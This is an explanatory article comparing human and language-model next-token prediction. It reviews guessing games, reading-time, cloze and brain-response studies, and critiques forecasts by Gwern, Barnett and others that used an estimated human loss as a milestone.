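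The team therefore also scored the models after rounding their probabilities to the nearest of the same eleven answers. When both people's and models' answers were rounded more coarsely, to 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90%, the models' perplexity rose significantly while people's hardly changed. This suggests that much of the models' advantage came from fine distinctions that people either could not make or did not express, especially between unlikely and very unlikely tokens.

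Pooling the answers adds another bias against people. No player saw enough samples at a position for the team to estimate that player's probabilities, so the team assumed that all people have the same ones, an assumption the original post calls "dubious". Suppose that half of the players give the true token a probability of 50% and the other half give it 5%. Their losses are 1 bit and 4.3 bits, or 2.7 bits on average. But the formula averages 1/h(y), which is 2 for the first half and 20 for the second, and the logarithm of that average is 3.5 bits. Combining the answers this way makes the group look worse than its average member, whereas Cover and King's committee did better than its best member.

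These effects are too large and too uncertain for a correction to yield a precise human loss. The comparison with models is more reliable than the human estimate itself, since the models went through the same procedure. The comparison also holds on just the 84 positions where the right answer was a whole word. Tokenization should matter less here than in the guessing game, because players only chose between two displayed tokens.

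### What peer review changed

A revised version of the paper appeared in 2024 in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The review led to the whole-word scores, the check for memorization and the tests with coarser rounding. In a later comment under the original post, Roger wrote that the first results had been "slightly overstated". He described the project as three weeks of work, done when he was "a very inexperienced researcher", and said he had underestimated how well reviewers can catch honest mistakes.

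The claim about which models beat people changed along the way, and it is not consistent even within the final paper.

| Where the claim appears | Smallest model that beats people |
|---|---|
| Original post, 2022 | A toy model with two layers on perplexity; a 125-million-parameter model on accuracy |
| First version of the paper, abstract | GPT-3 Ada (350 million parameters) |
| First version, conclusion | A model the size of GPT-1 |
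| Revised version, abstract | GPT-Neo-1.3B or GPT-2 large |
| Revised version, discussion | GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) |
| Roger's later comment | StableLM-1.6B, as an example of the smallest models in practical use |

In the revised discussion, the team adds that with enough practice some people may beat GPT-2 small and even GPT-Neo-1.3B, which doesn't fit well with the confident abstract. It is also odd that the abstract names GPT-2 large, because the description of the perplexity experiment mentions only GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and the two-layer model. Roger's own view of GPT-2 small is unclear because his sentence about it has an extra negative, but he seems to mean that he no longer considers the model clearly better than people.

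He remained confident that people lose badly to the smallest base models that anyone uses to generate text. (A base model has been trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant.) The evidence supports this more modest claim well. The evidence is weaker for models of around 100 million parameters, which are far smaller than those in general use today. GPT-Neo-125M beat every player at guessing tokens, but part of its lead came from word fragments and rare names, and the perplexity results for models of this size depend on how well people can express small probabilities.

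### Whether the contest was fair

Many readers of the original post thought the games put people at a disadvantage. One compared the result with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which people call superhuman because it beat players who had spent years on the game and were the best of a large population. Nobody has trained that way to predict tokens. Someone who replied guessed that the best possible human players would still lose to GPT-3, but was unsure about GPT-2.

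Another commenter proposed testing this by having people practise for days, plotting their scores against the logarithm of practice time, and extrapolating. The only evidence so far from these experiments comes from the seven most experienced players in the guessing game. Their scores make rapid improvement unlikely, but five hours of practice is a weak basis for predicting the effect of five years. A champion might learn the tokenizer and become well calibrated, overcoming two of the biggest handicaps of ordinary players.

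One commenter objected more radically that the games do not measure the relevant ability at all. The commenter argued that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see and hear, including words, but that people have no practice in turning those predictions into a typed token or a percentage. The commenter said that if GPT-3 were connected to a robot with a camera and had to play the same game on a screen with a mouse, it would fail without further training, but nobody would conclude that it is bad at predicting text. The commenter would instead estimate people's predictive ability from their skill at reading, writing and mathematics, where people were clearly ahead of the language models of 2022.

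That estimate only works if people, like language models, get these skills from being good at prediction. Another commenter questioned this, arguing that people have much more reason to learn what a speaker is trying to say and what mood they are in than to learn which of several equivalent phrasings they will choose. Perplexity may depend mostly on the phrasing, so people could understand text much better than GPT-3 without any part of their brain predicting tokens as well as GPT-3 does. The games can't settle this because they record only deliberate answers.

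The models had also learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The same commenter who proposed the robot estimated that people overtake language models after the equivalent of less than a billion tokens. This is a good argument against the claim that the models are better at learning language, but it does not affect the claim that they are better at predicting it. A forecaster who wants to use the human prediction loss as a threshold has to use the loss people actually get, even if it is high because they have read far less.

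Barnett accepted the measurements but objected to the post's description of models as "wildly superhuman at language modeling". People build language models to write, he argued, and most readers would take the phrase to mean that the models write better than humans. He gave the example of a robot that learns tennis by imitating human players. Most people, he said, would call it human-level when it plays as well as a human, even if it could predict an expert's next muscle movement long before then. The team replied that "language modeling" is the ordinary name for the models' training task.

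He also argued that people are better than models on whole articles, because a model of that time would eventually write something that no human would write. Another commenter disagreed because the log probability a model gives to an article is the sum of the log probabilities it gives to the individual tokens, and models predict those better than people do. He was talking about how probable the model's own text would be as human writing, while the other commenter was talking about how much probability a model gives to human text.

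A model can be very good at predicting text and bad at writing it. Suppose a model has the right probabilities, except that at each position it gives 1% to words that make no sense there. This raises its loss by less than 0.015 bits per token, but if it writes 100 tokens, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is nonsense. A careful human writer would not make such a mistake in a short paragraph, but when predicting someone else's paragraph, their loss would exceed that of the right probabilities by far more than 0.015 bits per token.

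## What reading times and fill-in-the-blank tests show about human prediction

In the games described so far, people stated their predictions. If the brain predicts words automatically during reading, as one critic of the Redwood experiments argued, people might predict better when nobody asks them to guess. Psychologists study these automatic predictions by timing how long readers spend on each word, or by recording the brain's electrical response to it. Readers spend less time on predictable words, and their brains respond less strongly. Neither measurement is a probability, so researchers compare both with probabilities from language models or from other people's guesses.

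### How researchers fit surprisal to reading times

In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a device records how long the person's eyes rest on each word. Much of this research uses two collections of English reading times. For the Natural Stories Corpus, 181 people read ten stories totaling 10,245 words at their own pace. For the Dundee Corpus, researchers tracked the eyes of 10 people as they read 67 newspaper editorials totaling 51,501 words.

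Researchers first fit a baseline formula that estimates each reading time from simple features, such as the word's length and its position in the sentence. They then add the word's surprisal according to a language model. In simplified form, the full formula is

time = a + b × length + c × position + d × surprisal.

A computer finds the values of a, b, c and d that best match the data. The model's score is how much more probable the full formula makes the actual reading times than the baseline does. A model scores well if readers slow down on the words it gives a high surprisal.

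This score does not show how well readers predict. Suppose readers spend 40 milliseconds longer on one word than on another of the same length. Model A gives the two words surprisals of 6 and 2 bits, and model B gives them 3 and 1. Both models fit the reading times perfectly, with d = 10 milliseconds per bit for A and 20 for B, although A's average surprisal is twice B's. A model with surprisals of 7 and 3 bits would fit just as well, because lowering a by 10 milliseconds offsets the extra bit. Reading times can therefore suggest which words readers find more surprising, but we can't calculate the readers' loss from them.

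### What a cloze test can measure

In a cloze test, people read the beginning of a sentence and write the next word. The share of people who write a particular word is its cloze probability. This measure works well for common answers but is very imprecise for rare ones.

The Provo Corpus, a set of 55 short passages, has about 40 answers for each word. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would write a certain word. There is a 96% chance that none of the 40 people writes it, which makes its estimated probability zero and its surprisal infinite. If one person does write it, the estimate is 1 in 40, which is 25 times too high. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that it would take many millions of participants to measure the difference between two improbable words reliably. (LLMs are large language models.)

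Researchers avoid infinite surprisals by adjusting the counts. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) add 1 to the number of people who wrote the word and 200 to the total number of answers. With 40 answers, a word that nobody wrote gets a probability of 1/240, which is a surprisal of 7.9 bits, whether its true probability is one in 500 or one in a million. A word that all 40 people wrote gets a probability of 41/240, or 17%. Nair and Oh chose this adjustment because it gave the best fit to reading times. It is unsuitable for calculating people's loss, because the result would depend mostly on the number 200.

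Cloze tests have some problems that more participants would not solve. If everyone thinks "coffee" has a 60% chance of coming next and "tea" 40%, the cloze probability of "coffee" is 100% when they all write their best guess, but 60% when they answer at random in proportion to their beliefs. Participants also have unlimited time to think, unlike someone reading at normal speed.

Nair and Oh compared how well cloze answers and the surprisals of GPT-2 small predict six sets of reading times. GPT-2 predicted four of them better, and neither predictor did well on the other two. GPT-2's advantage could mean that readers have finer expectations than their cloze answers reveal, or it could result from having so few answers. To test this, Nair and Oh drew only as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers and estimated its probabilities from those counts. GPT-2 then lost its advantage, so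 much of the weakness of cloze tests may come from small samples rather than poor predictions.

GPT-2's fit to reading times also got worse when Nair and Oh merged words with similar meanings, such as "couch" and "sofa", or stopped GPT-2 from telling rare words apart. Fine distinctions between words help explain reading times, but it is still unclear whether readers predict at that level of detail.

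### The turning point

In early studies, better language models also fit reading times better. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) reports this general pattern for over two dozen models. From about 2022, studies of larger models found the opposite. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. In every family, the smallest model fit best, and the fit got worse with each increase in size.

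To find where the relationship reverses, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The eight models they used have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. On both Natural Stories and Dundee, most of the models fit reading times best after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. Model size made no systematic difference at that point, but by the end of training, larger models fit worse.

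Oh and Schuler also trained eight smaller models, with 6 to 70 million parameters, on about 21 billion tokens each. At the end of training, a model with about 20 million parameters fit reading times best. Smaller models were worse at both fitting reading times and predicting text, while larger models predicted text better but fit reading times less well. Oh and Linzen later found the same rise and fall in fit on both corpora with a wide range of models.

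### Memory for facts, phrases and earlier text

Oh and Linzen explain the decline by arguing that recent models predict words that ordinary readers can't. One reason is factual knowledge. A reader who sees "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" can predict "Tupelo" only if they have learned this fact and still remember it. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also forget much less of what they have seen. In a passage from the Provo Corpus, Llama 3 gave high probabilities to the names of several astronomers, including the correct one, Carrington.

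The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Oh and Schuler (2022) found that the larger the model, the more it underestimated the time people spend reading names, other nouns and adjectives. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) split the words of four corpora into five groups by frequency. As model size increased, the fit to reading times declined most sharply for the rarest fifth of words, which larger models predicted much better than smaller ones.

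But names differ from other words in more than their predictability. Readers take longer to process "Elvis Presley" than "a singer", partly because the name brings many associations to mind. A reader who has seen "Elvis" might fully expect "Presley" and still slow down, so underestimated reading times do not prove that readers failed to predict the word.

In one study that Oh and Linzen cite, some additional training on biology and physics textbooks improved models' fit to the reading times of people who knew those subjects, but too much made the fit worse.

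Oh and Linzen hypothesize that models' advantage in predicting facts may extend to set phrases. "Beans" is easy to predict after "spill the", but a model has probably stored many more such expressions than any one reader, including some from dialects the reader doesn't know. Models can also memorize famous documents that most people could not recite, such as the Declaration of Independence.

The third advantage is recall of earlier text. Most current models are Transformers, neural networks that can use every word in their input, however early it appeared. If a text mentions onions and returns to them thousands of words later, a Transformer can use the first mention to predict the second. A person reading a long novel may have forgotten a minor character's name by the time it comes up again.

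When a text repeated an earlier passage, models gave the repeated words probabilities close to 1, but people predicted them less accurately. People who read the repeated passage also sped up less than would be expected if they remembered it word for word. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that readers make excellent predictions they can't express, because the results include reading times as well as guesses.

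Other researchers have weakened models' access to earlier words by showing them only a few recent words or by giving recent words more weight. Both changes improved the fit to reading times. Memory might also explain why models underestimate how much readers slow down on misleading sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. A model may keep both interpretations available while a reader commits to the wrong one. However, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprisal from a suitable language model can account for these slowdowns, so the underestimation may be limited to particular models.

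Most of this evidence is correlational. Researchers can experiment on a model by changing its training data or memory, but a better fit to reading times does not prove that readers slow down for the same reason. Oh and Linzen call the evidence "observational and preliminary". They propose testing readers' knowledge of particular facts and then timing them on sentences that contain those facts. To study short-term memory, they suggest using texts that require readers to remember a list, varying its length and the amount of text before it comes up again.

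### Word pairs and brain responses

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a different explanation for the turning point. They argue that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics about n-grams, which are sequences of n words. One such statistic is how often "tea" follows "of". On the Provo Corpus, the frequencies of single words and word pairs correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as the sequences got longer.

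After about 2 billion training tokens, Pythia models' predictions are closest to the statistics of two- and three-word sequences and also fit reading times best. Michaelov and Levy found the same relationship in two other families of models and in a second set of eye-tracking data, from 14 people who read a novel. On this account, the fit later declines because models move beyond simple word statistics, whether or not they predict better than people.

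Michaelov and Levy base the idea on the speed of reading. The eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain must start planning that movement even earlier. It probably has not finished working out what the previous words mean by then, so eye movements may depend on quick, shallow expectations. Readers could form better predictions, but too late to affect their eye movements.

The experiments that limited models' memory do not settle the disagreement, because a model given only a few recent words also behaves more like an n-gram model. Michaelov and Levy's own evidence is correlational too. At their best, the neural models fit reading times slightly better than the n-grams did, perhaps because they also capture some of the words' meaning or estimate rare sequences better.

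The N400 is an electrical brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a person sees a word, and it is weaker when the word fits its context. In *So Cloze yet so Far*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021) used recordings from 334 people to test whether cloze answers or language models predict this signal better. They left out words that nobody had written in the cloze test, because including them would have given the models an unfair advantage. GPT-3, RoBERTa and ALBERT still predicted the N400 better than the cloze answers did.

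This suggests that the brain is sensitive to statistical patterns that cloze answers do not capture, but it does not show that the brain predicts as well as GPT-3. Fitting surprisal to the N400 also involves a free scale, so a good fit does not measure the size of people's loss. The cloze probabilities may again have been at a disadvantage because they came from groups of only 30 people.

The models that match the N400 best are also far larger than those that match reading times best. *The more human-like the language model* compares 43 models and finds that OPT-6.7B and GPT-J match the N400 best. Each has around 300 times as many parameters as the small model at the turning point for reading times. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) compares the two measures directly, using Pythia models, nine N400 studies and four sets of reading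 times. After the first 2 billion training tokens, larger models and more training improved the fit to the N400 but worsened the fit to reading times.

### Why the turning point is not a human-level loss

There is some reason to treat the turning point as a human-level loss. When Oh and Schuler plotted the fit to reading times against perplexity, models of different sizes lay on one continuous curve. This suggests that the fit depends on how well a model predicts text, whatever its size. The turning point's location at 20 million parameters is also plausible, since the models that beat all or nearly all of the players in Redwood's guessing game were much larger, with 125 million parameters.

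But a model can do worst on the same words that readers find hard without having the same loss as readers, as the example of models A and B showed. The best-fitting model also depends on which human behaviour researchers try to explain. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found that larger Pythia models match cloze answers better, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

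| Human data | Effect of a larger model | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading times | Worse fit after about 2 billion tokens | Better fit up to about 2 billion tokens, then worse |
| N400 | Better fit after about 2 billion tokens | Little change up to about 2 billion tokens, then better fit |
| Cloze answers | Better fit | Better fit at first, with a slight decline late in training |

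The turning point for reading times may also depend on details of the analysis. Oh and Schuler left word frequency out of their baseline formula and acknowledge that including it might change exactly where the peak falls. Some of their smallest models peaked at about 4 billion tokens instead of 2 billion.

Whatever the turning point shows about reading, it would be a poor threshold for forecasting when AI can do the work that people do. A forecaster who used it would have to call a model with about 20 million parameters "human level", yet Eldan and Li observed that even models with 125 million parameters rarely write more than a few coherent words.

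### How an average can hide ability

Suppose that a model beats a person by 0.5 nats on 95% of tokens, which depend on things like spelling, common phrases and familiar names. The other 5% require reasoning, and there the person beats the model by 2 nats. The model's overall advantage is

0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.375 nats per token.

The person's perplexity is 45% higher than the model's, even though the person is much better at predicting the tokens that require reasoning. To match the model's perplexity, the person would need a loss 9.5 nats lower than the model's on those tokens, which means giving the right token a probability more than 13,000 times as high as the model does.

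If the model catches up with the person on all the reasoning tokens, its average loss falls by only 0.1 nats. It could achieve almost the same reduction by improving 0.1 nats on the easy tokens, without learning anything about reasoning. The average loss alone does not distinguish between these two kinds of progress.

These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence about which tokens people actually predict better than models. The Redwood team found a smaller gap between people and models on whole words, but the models were still ahead. Cloze tests suggest that people may do better where everyday knowledge leaves few sensible answers. *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (Jacobs and McCarthy, 2020) found that three neural models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially nouns, verbs and other content words.

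Jacobs and Grobol found a similar gap with 3,085 sentence beginnings, each completed by at least 100 people. For example, people most often completed "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with "hive", while Pythia-2.8B gave the highest probability to "swarm". Across all the sentences, Pythia-2.8B gave a probability of only about 25% to words that about 75% of people wrote.

If the true probability of such a word is 75%, the people's distribution has an expected loss about 0.55 nats lower than the model's, treating all other words as a single alternative. If it is 25%, the model's loss is lower by the same amount. Psychologists wrote these sentence beginnings for experiments, so there is no large body of real text to show which distribution is more accurate. The 75% is also the share of a group who wrote the word, and when everyone writes their best guess, the group looks more certain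 than any of its members is.

Oh and Linzen expect the opposite pattern when a sentence depends on a fact. A reader who does not know where Elvis was born will probably spread their expectations over many cities, while a model concentrates its probability on Tupelo. Oh and Linzen leave open whether people have knowledge that models lack.

None of these studies compared people and models on just the tokens that require reasoning, such as the answer to a calculation or the name of the murderer near the end of a detective story. A fair test would have to select those tokens before collecting any predictions. If researchers picked the tokens people happened to predict best, people would appear to have an advantage even if they had only been lucky.

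## Forecasts that took an estimated human loss as the threshold

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, nobody had tested people and language models on the same web text. GPT-3's loss fell on the same smooth curve as the losses of smaller models, and forecasters wanted to know where human loss would fall on it. They had Shannon's bounds for letters, a few betting scores, and the widely quoted human perplexity of 12.

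### Where the human perplexity of 12 came from

The figure comes from Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*. They took 400 sentences from English newspapers, cut each one after its eighth word, and had 24 language models finish it. At each step, the models added the word to which they assigned the highest probability. One sentence began "Wednesday was the first day at school for" and went on to name quadruplets, but one of the weakest models continued it with "the first time in the first time in the", and so on.

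The team then mixed these completions with the real sentences and asked 288 native speakers to rate them from 0 ("clearly unhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"). A model's score was its number of 3s divided by its number of 0s. The best model had a perplexity of 33.6 and a score of 3.51, while the real sentences scored 7.95. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the models' scores and the logarithms of their perplexities, and extended it to a score of 7.95, where the perplexity was 12.

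No one in this experiment predicted any words. Shen and colleagues describe the figure of 12 as an estimate for "a human-comparable language model", but they label it "Human (estimated)" in their results, which may have misled later readers.

The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the best model and another good one (perplexity 45.3, score 2.39) reaches a score of 7.95 at a perplexity of about 10. If the score instead grows by a fixed percentage for each 1% fall in perplexity, the same two models give a perplexity of about 18. The cubic's good fit to the 24 models is little help in choosing between curves for a score more than twice as high as any model's.

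The estimate also depends on how often raters mistook real sentences for machine text. For every eight real sentences they called clearly human, they called one clearly unhuman, often because it was unusual or contained technical terms. One reader later pointed out that if raters had never made this mistake, the method would have given people a perplexity of 1, which would mean they could predict every word of a newspaper with certainty.

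A more basic problem is that the ratings depend only on each model's first choices. If two models always had the same first choice, but one gave it a probability of 90% and the other 50%, they would write identical sentences and get identical scores despite having different perplexities. The data include a milder mismatch, where a model with a perplexity of 35.9 scored 1.54 and one with a slightly worse perplexity of 37.5 scored 2.60.

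Shen and colleagues thought Shannon's work supported their result. They credit him with a lower bound of 0.648 bits per character, which gives a perplexity of 2^(0.648 × 5.5) = 11.8 for words of 5.5 characters. But that bound is for an ideal predictor, and Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits per character gives a perplexity of about 142.

They also applied their method to top-1 accuracy and estimated that a human-comparable model would guess 40.5% of words correctly. People guessed 28% of words correctly in the study by Goldstein's team and 26% in the one by Owens's team. The texts and tasks differed, but a gap this large suggests that the curves do not describe human prediction.

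### The comparison with GPT-3

Omohundro's 2020 slide put this human figure of 12 next to 35.8 for GPT-2 and 20.5 for GPT-3, which made people look like the best predictors. But the models' scores were for the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, while the human figure was for the One Billion Word Benchmark, the newspaper collection that Shen and colleagues used. OpenAI did not report a GPT-3 score on the One Billion Word Benchmark because it overlapped with the model's training data.

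Shlegeris and colleagues consider the mismatch a small problem compared with the extrapolation. GPT-2 scored 42.2 on the One Billion Word Benchmark, so the two collections were about equally hard for it. If GPT-3's score changed by the same proportion between the collections, it would be about 24 on that benchmark.

The ranking reverses when human loss is measured by actual betting scores. The best of Cover and King's 12 players had a loss of 1.29 bits per character, or a word-level perplexity of about 137 at 5.5 characters per word. The average player's loss was 1.59 bits per character, or a perplexity of about 430. These players bet on a biography rather than newspaper articles, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 137 and 20.5.

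### Gwern's estimate of 2.2 million times more computing power

Later in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked on the online forum LessWrong where human level lay on GPT-3's loss curve. He had read a passage in which the writer Gwern Branwen called GPT-2 "near-human" and put its loss at 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73. Kokotajlo concluded that he would predict web text about as well as GPT-2 and much worse than GPT-3.

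GPT-3's validation loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, although Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, writes of GPT-3 "halving the validation loss". He compared losses in different units. He derived GPT-2's loss of 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats, from a perplexity of 10, while GPT-3's loss of 1.73 is in nats.

Gwern rejected Kokotajlo's conclusion and argued that GPT-3 still performed well below people. The only test he could find with scores for people and both models was LAMBADA, the missing-word test for which OpenAI gave a human perplexity of 1 to 2 without citing a source. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0, or 1.92 after seeing a few examples, and Gwern concluded that it had "somewhere around twice the absolute error of a human".

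This test favours people. Its creators kept only passages where human readers had supplied the right word, so a good human score was guaranteed.

For the sake of a forecast, Gwern assumed that GPT-3 would also have to halve its loss on web text to match people. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found that loss falls as a power of the computing power used for training. A chart in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives a formula of this kind:

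loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048).

C is the amount of computation in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10^15 calculations per second. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, for which the formula correctly gives a loss of 1.73. For a loss of 0.86, C must be (2.57/0.86)^(1/0.048), or about 8 billion. Dividing by 3,640 gives Gwern's multiplier of 2.2 million. Exactly half of GPT-3's loss is slightly above 0.86 and would take 1.9 million times as much computation as GPT-3, because the exponent is so small that rounding the loss noticeably changes the multiplier.

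Gwern used the multiplier to estimate two dates. If the computing power of the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, he calculated, it would grow 2.2 million times in 22 doublings, by about 2027. He thought this "a little unlikely". The correct number is 21 doublings, which makes the 2027 estimate a few months too late. For the second date, he assumed that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million, so a model at his estimated human level would have cost some $10 trillion in 2020. If better hardware and algorithms halved that cost every 16 months, it would fall to $1 billion in 2038.

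The dates differ mainly because the first forecast includes growth in spending. On the same cost trend, the 2027 training run would still cost about $400 billion.

Lukas Finnveden, who had made his own extrapolations from GPT-3, objected that Gwern had combined the human score on LAMBADA with the slow rate of improvement on general web text. Models were improving much faster on LAMBADA. Finnveden estimated that if progress continued at the rates seen on tests like this one, a training run of about 10^27 calculations might be enough to match human performance on them. That is around 3,000 times as much computation as GPT-3 used, while Gwern had estimated 2.2 million times as much.

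Gwern took the assumption of twice the human error from perplexities but mistakenly applied it to the loss. Halving any perplexity lowers the loss by only 0.69 nats, so GPT-3's loss would have to fall to 1.04, rather than 0.86, to reach the human level. According to the formula, that takes about 40,000 times as much computing power as GPT-3.

Gwern's target is also implausibly low. At 4.5 characters per token, 0.86 nats is 0.28 bits per character, less than half of Shannon's lower bound for an ideal predictor. The formula can give such a low loss because it has no floor, so the predicted loss approaches zero as computing power grows. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted two years later has a floor of 1.69 nats per token. They used a different text and tokenizer, but with similar ones, no amount of computing power would bring the loss down to 0.86.

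Gwern estimated human performance at 0.7 bits per character. When a reader asked for a source, he said he had rounded down from published estimates of the entropy of English. He argued that the experiments behind those estimates underestimated people because they used few kinds of writing, gave participants little practice and included no logic puzzles. More practice might well have helped, but the best participant in Cover and King's experiment was still at 1.29 bits per character after spending five hours on 75 letters.

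The 0.7 figure is also inconsistent with the 0.86 nats, and the comparison with GPT-3 depends on the assumed number of characters per token, which Gwern later suggested was roughly three.

| Meaning of "human level" | Loss in nats per token | Computing power needed, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of GPT-3's loss, as Gwern rounded it | 0.86 | 2.2 million times |
| Half of GPT-3's perplexity | 1.04 | about 40,000 times |
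| 0.7 bits per character, 3 characters per token | 1.46 | about 38 times |
| 0.7 bits per character, 4.5 characters per token | 2.18 | GPT-3 is already past it |

### FactorialCode's estimate that GPT-3 had passed people

A commenter called FactorialCode reached the opposite conclusion in the same discussion. Their tests of GPT-3's tokenizer had given about 4 characters per token, which makes GPT-3's loss

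1.73/(0.693 × 4) = 0.62 bits per character.

FactorialCode compared this with a range of 0.65 to 1.10 from a later refinement of Shannon's bounds and wrote that GPT-3 was "probably already well into the superhuman realm".

That range is for the entropy of printed text, which is the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve. If it applied to GPT-3's test text, GPT-3's loss would be below that minimum. More likely, the texts differ or the assumed token length is wrong. At 3 characters per token, for example, GPT-3's loss would be 0.83 bits per character.

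The conclusion still holds under a fairer comparison, because both 0.62 and 0.83 are far below 1.29. The Redwood team's experiments later supported FactorialCode, whom the team credited with a similar claim in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*.

FactorialCode also suggested why GPT-3 might predict better than people without being more intelligent. Much of the uncertainty in text comes from details that readers ignore because they hardly affect the meaning. Another commenter's example was whether a writer will use "that's" or "that is". FactorialCode said that models of images and sound similarly learn fine detail fairly easily, but only a strong model gets the large-scale structure right.

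### Whether predicting as well as a person requires general intelligence

Kokotajlo cared about the answer because he worried that an AI could predict internet text as well as a person only if it were an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI about as capable as people at everything important. If so, and if the scaling trends continued, a GPT-4, 5 or 6 would predict that well and would therefore be an AGI.

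GPT-3 clearly was not one. Kokotajlo wrote that if it still predicted better than people, that "pretty much falsifies the hypothesis". He would then expect even a GPT-6 or GPT-7 to have "massive blind spots".

Gwern explained why the question mattered for pretraining, the practice of training a model to predict text before using it for anything else. The argument for pretraining was that language draws on logic, causal reasoning and knowledge of the world, so a model could match people's loss only by learning all of these about as well as people do. GPT-3 had not learned them that well. If it had matched people's loss anyway, that would show that models can compensate for poor reasoning by memorizing enough quotations and stock phrases, and that a low loss does not guarantee the other abilities. Gwern thought that GPT-3 had not matched people's loss, so he thought the argument still held.

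The Redwood experiments count strongly against Kokotajlo's version of the hypothesis. Even models with around a billion parameters beat people at next-token prediction, and those models are not generally intelligent. The hypothesis could still hold if the brain makes much better predictions than people can report, but there is little evidence that its predictions are as good as GPT-3's.

Kokotajlo's second step, which infers that later models will have massive blind spots if the hypothesis is false, is much weaker. A model that beats people without general intelligence might still acquire it as its loss keeps falling. If it learns the easy tokens first and reasoning last, it could beat people's average loss before it has learned most of the reasoning.

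Gwern's own theory predicts this order. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he argues that neural networks are "lazy" and begin with memorized fragments and superficial patterns. They learn arithmetic only once they have seen more sums than they could memorize. On that account, a model need not have learned to reason by the time it matches people's loss, so the failure of Kokotajlo's hypothesis leaves most of the case for pretraining intact, although the human score can no longer serve as a milestone.

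### Barnett's extrapolation from eight benchmarks

In *Forecasting Progress in Language Models* (2021), Matthew Barnett forecast when language models would reach 0.6 bits per character, the lower bound that Shannon had calculated from one person's guesses. He collected record scores from a website that tracks AI research, using the eight language modelling benchmarks that had at least five record-setting papers and at least one result from 2020 or later. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the records over time and found the date at which it would reach the threshold.

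He fitted the lines in two ways. In the first, he counted each new record once, on its publication date. In the second, he entered the current record every 14 days, so a long-standing record counted many times.

| Benchmark | Type of text | Date, counting each record once | Date, counting every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| Text8 | Wikipedia | March 2022 | March 2025 |
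| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia | June 2022 | October 2024 |
| enwik8 | Wikipedia | June 2022 | February 2023 |
| Hutter Prize | Wikipedia | June 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank, by word | Newspaper | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | Newspaper | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Penn Treebank, by character | Newspaper | November 2034 | April 2035 |

The first method gives a median date of 18 June 2022 and a mean of 23 December 2024. Barnett concluded that human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two unless the trends broke down soon. He added that he had "merely used linear regression" and that the result was not his considered opinion. The second method moves the median to late December 2024 and the mean to January 2026.

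The median is early largely because five of the eight benchmarks come from Wikipedia, and these have the five earliest dates in the first method. The median date for the three newspaper benchmarks is January 2029. Enwik8 and the Hutter Prize use essentially the same text, yet their dates in the second method are two years apart.

Forecasts of when models would reach the estimated human loss on the Penn Treebank differ by ten years depending on whether the models predict words or characters. The text's entropy is the same either way, so the difference must come from the models' record scores. GPT-3 had set a record for words, and researchers may have tested fewer large models on characters.

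Forecasting with a straight line is risky because the line eventually predicts a loss below zero. Under the formula from the GPT-3 paper, ten times more computing power lowers the loss by about 10%, so each further reduction of the same size takes a larger increase in computing power. One commenter worried that coherence over long passages might improve more slowly than the average loss and would need its own measure.

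### Why 0.6 was not a human score

Barnett defined human-level performance as a loss equal to the entropy of the text, so his threshold was an estimate of that entropy. He acknowledged that, technically, a model with that loss "would have superhuman performance". He also quoted Shannon's warning that the lower bound holds only for an ideal predictor.

Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits per character is nearer to a human score, but GPT-3 had already passed it. GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 per word on the Penn Treebank is about 0.78 bits per character. Barnett did not find this surprising, because predicting the next character is "not a task we should expect humans to be skilled at". If he had used the human score, he would have forecast a date in the past. He used the entropy because he wanted to know when models would write as well as people, and he found some support for this choice in Shen's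 perplexity of 12, which is close to Shannon's lower bound.

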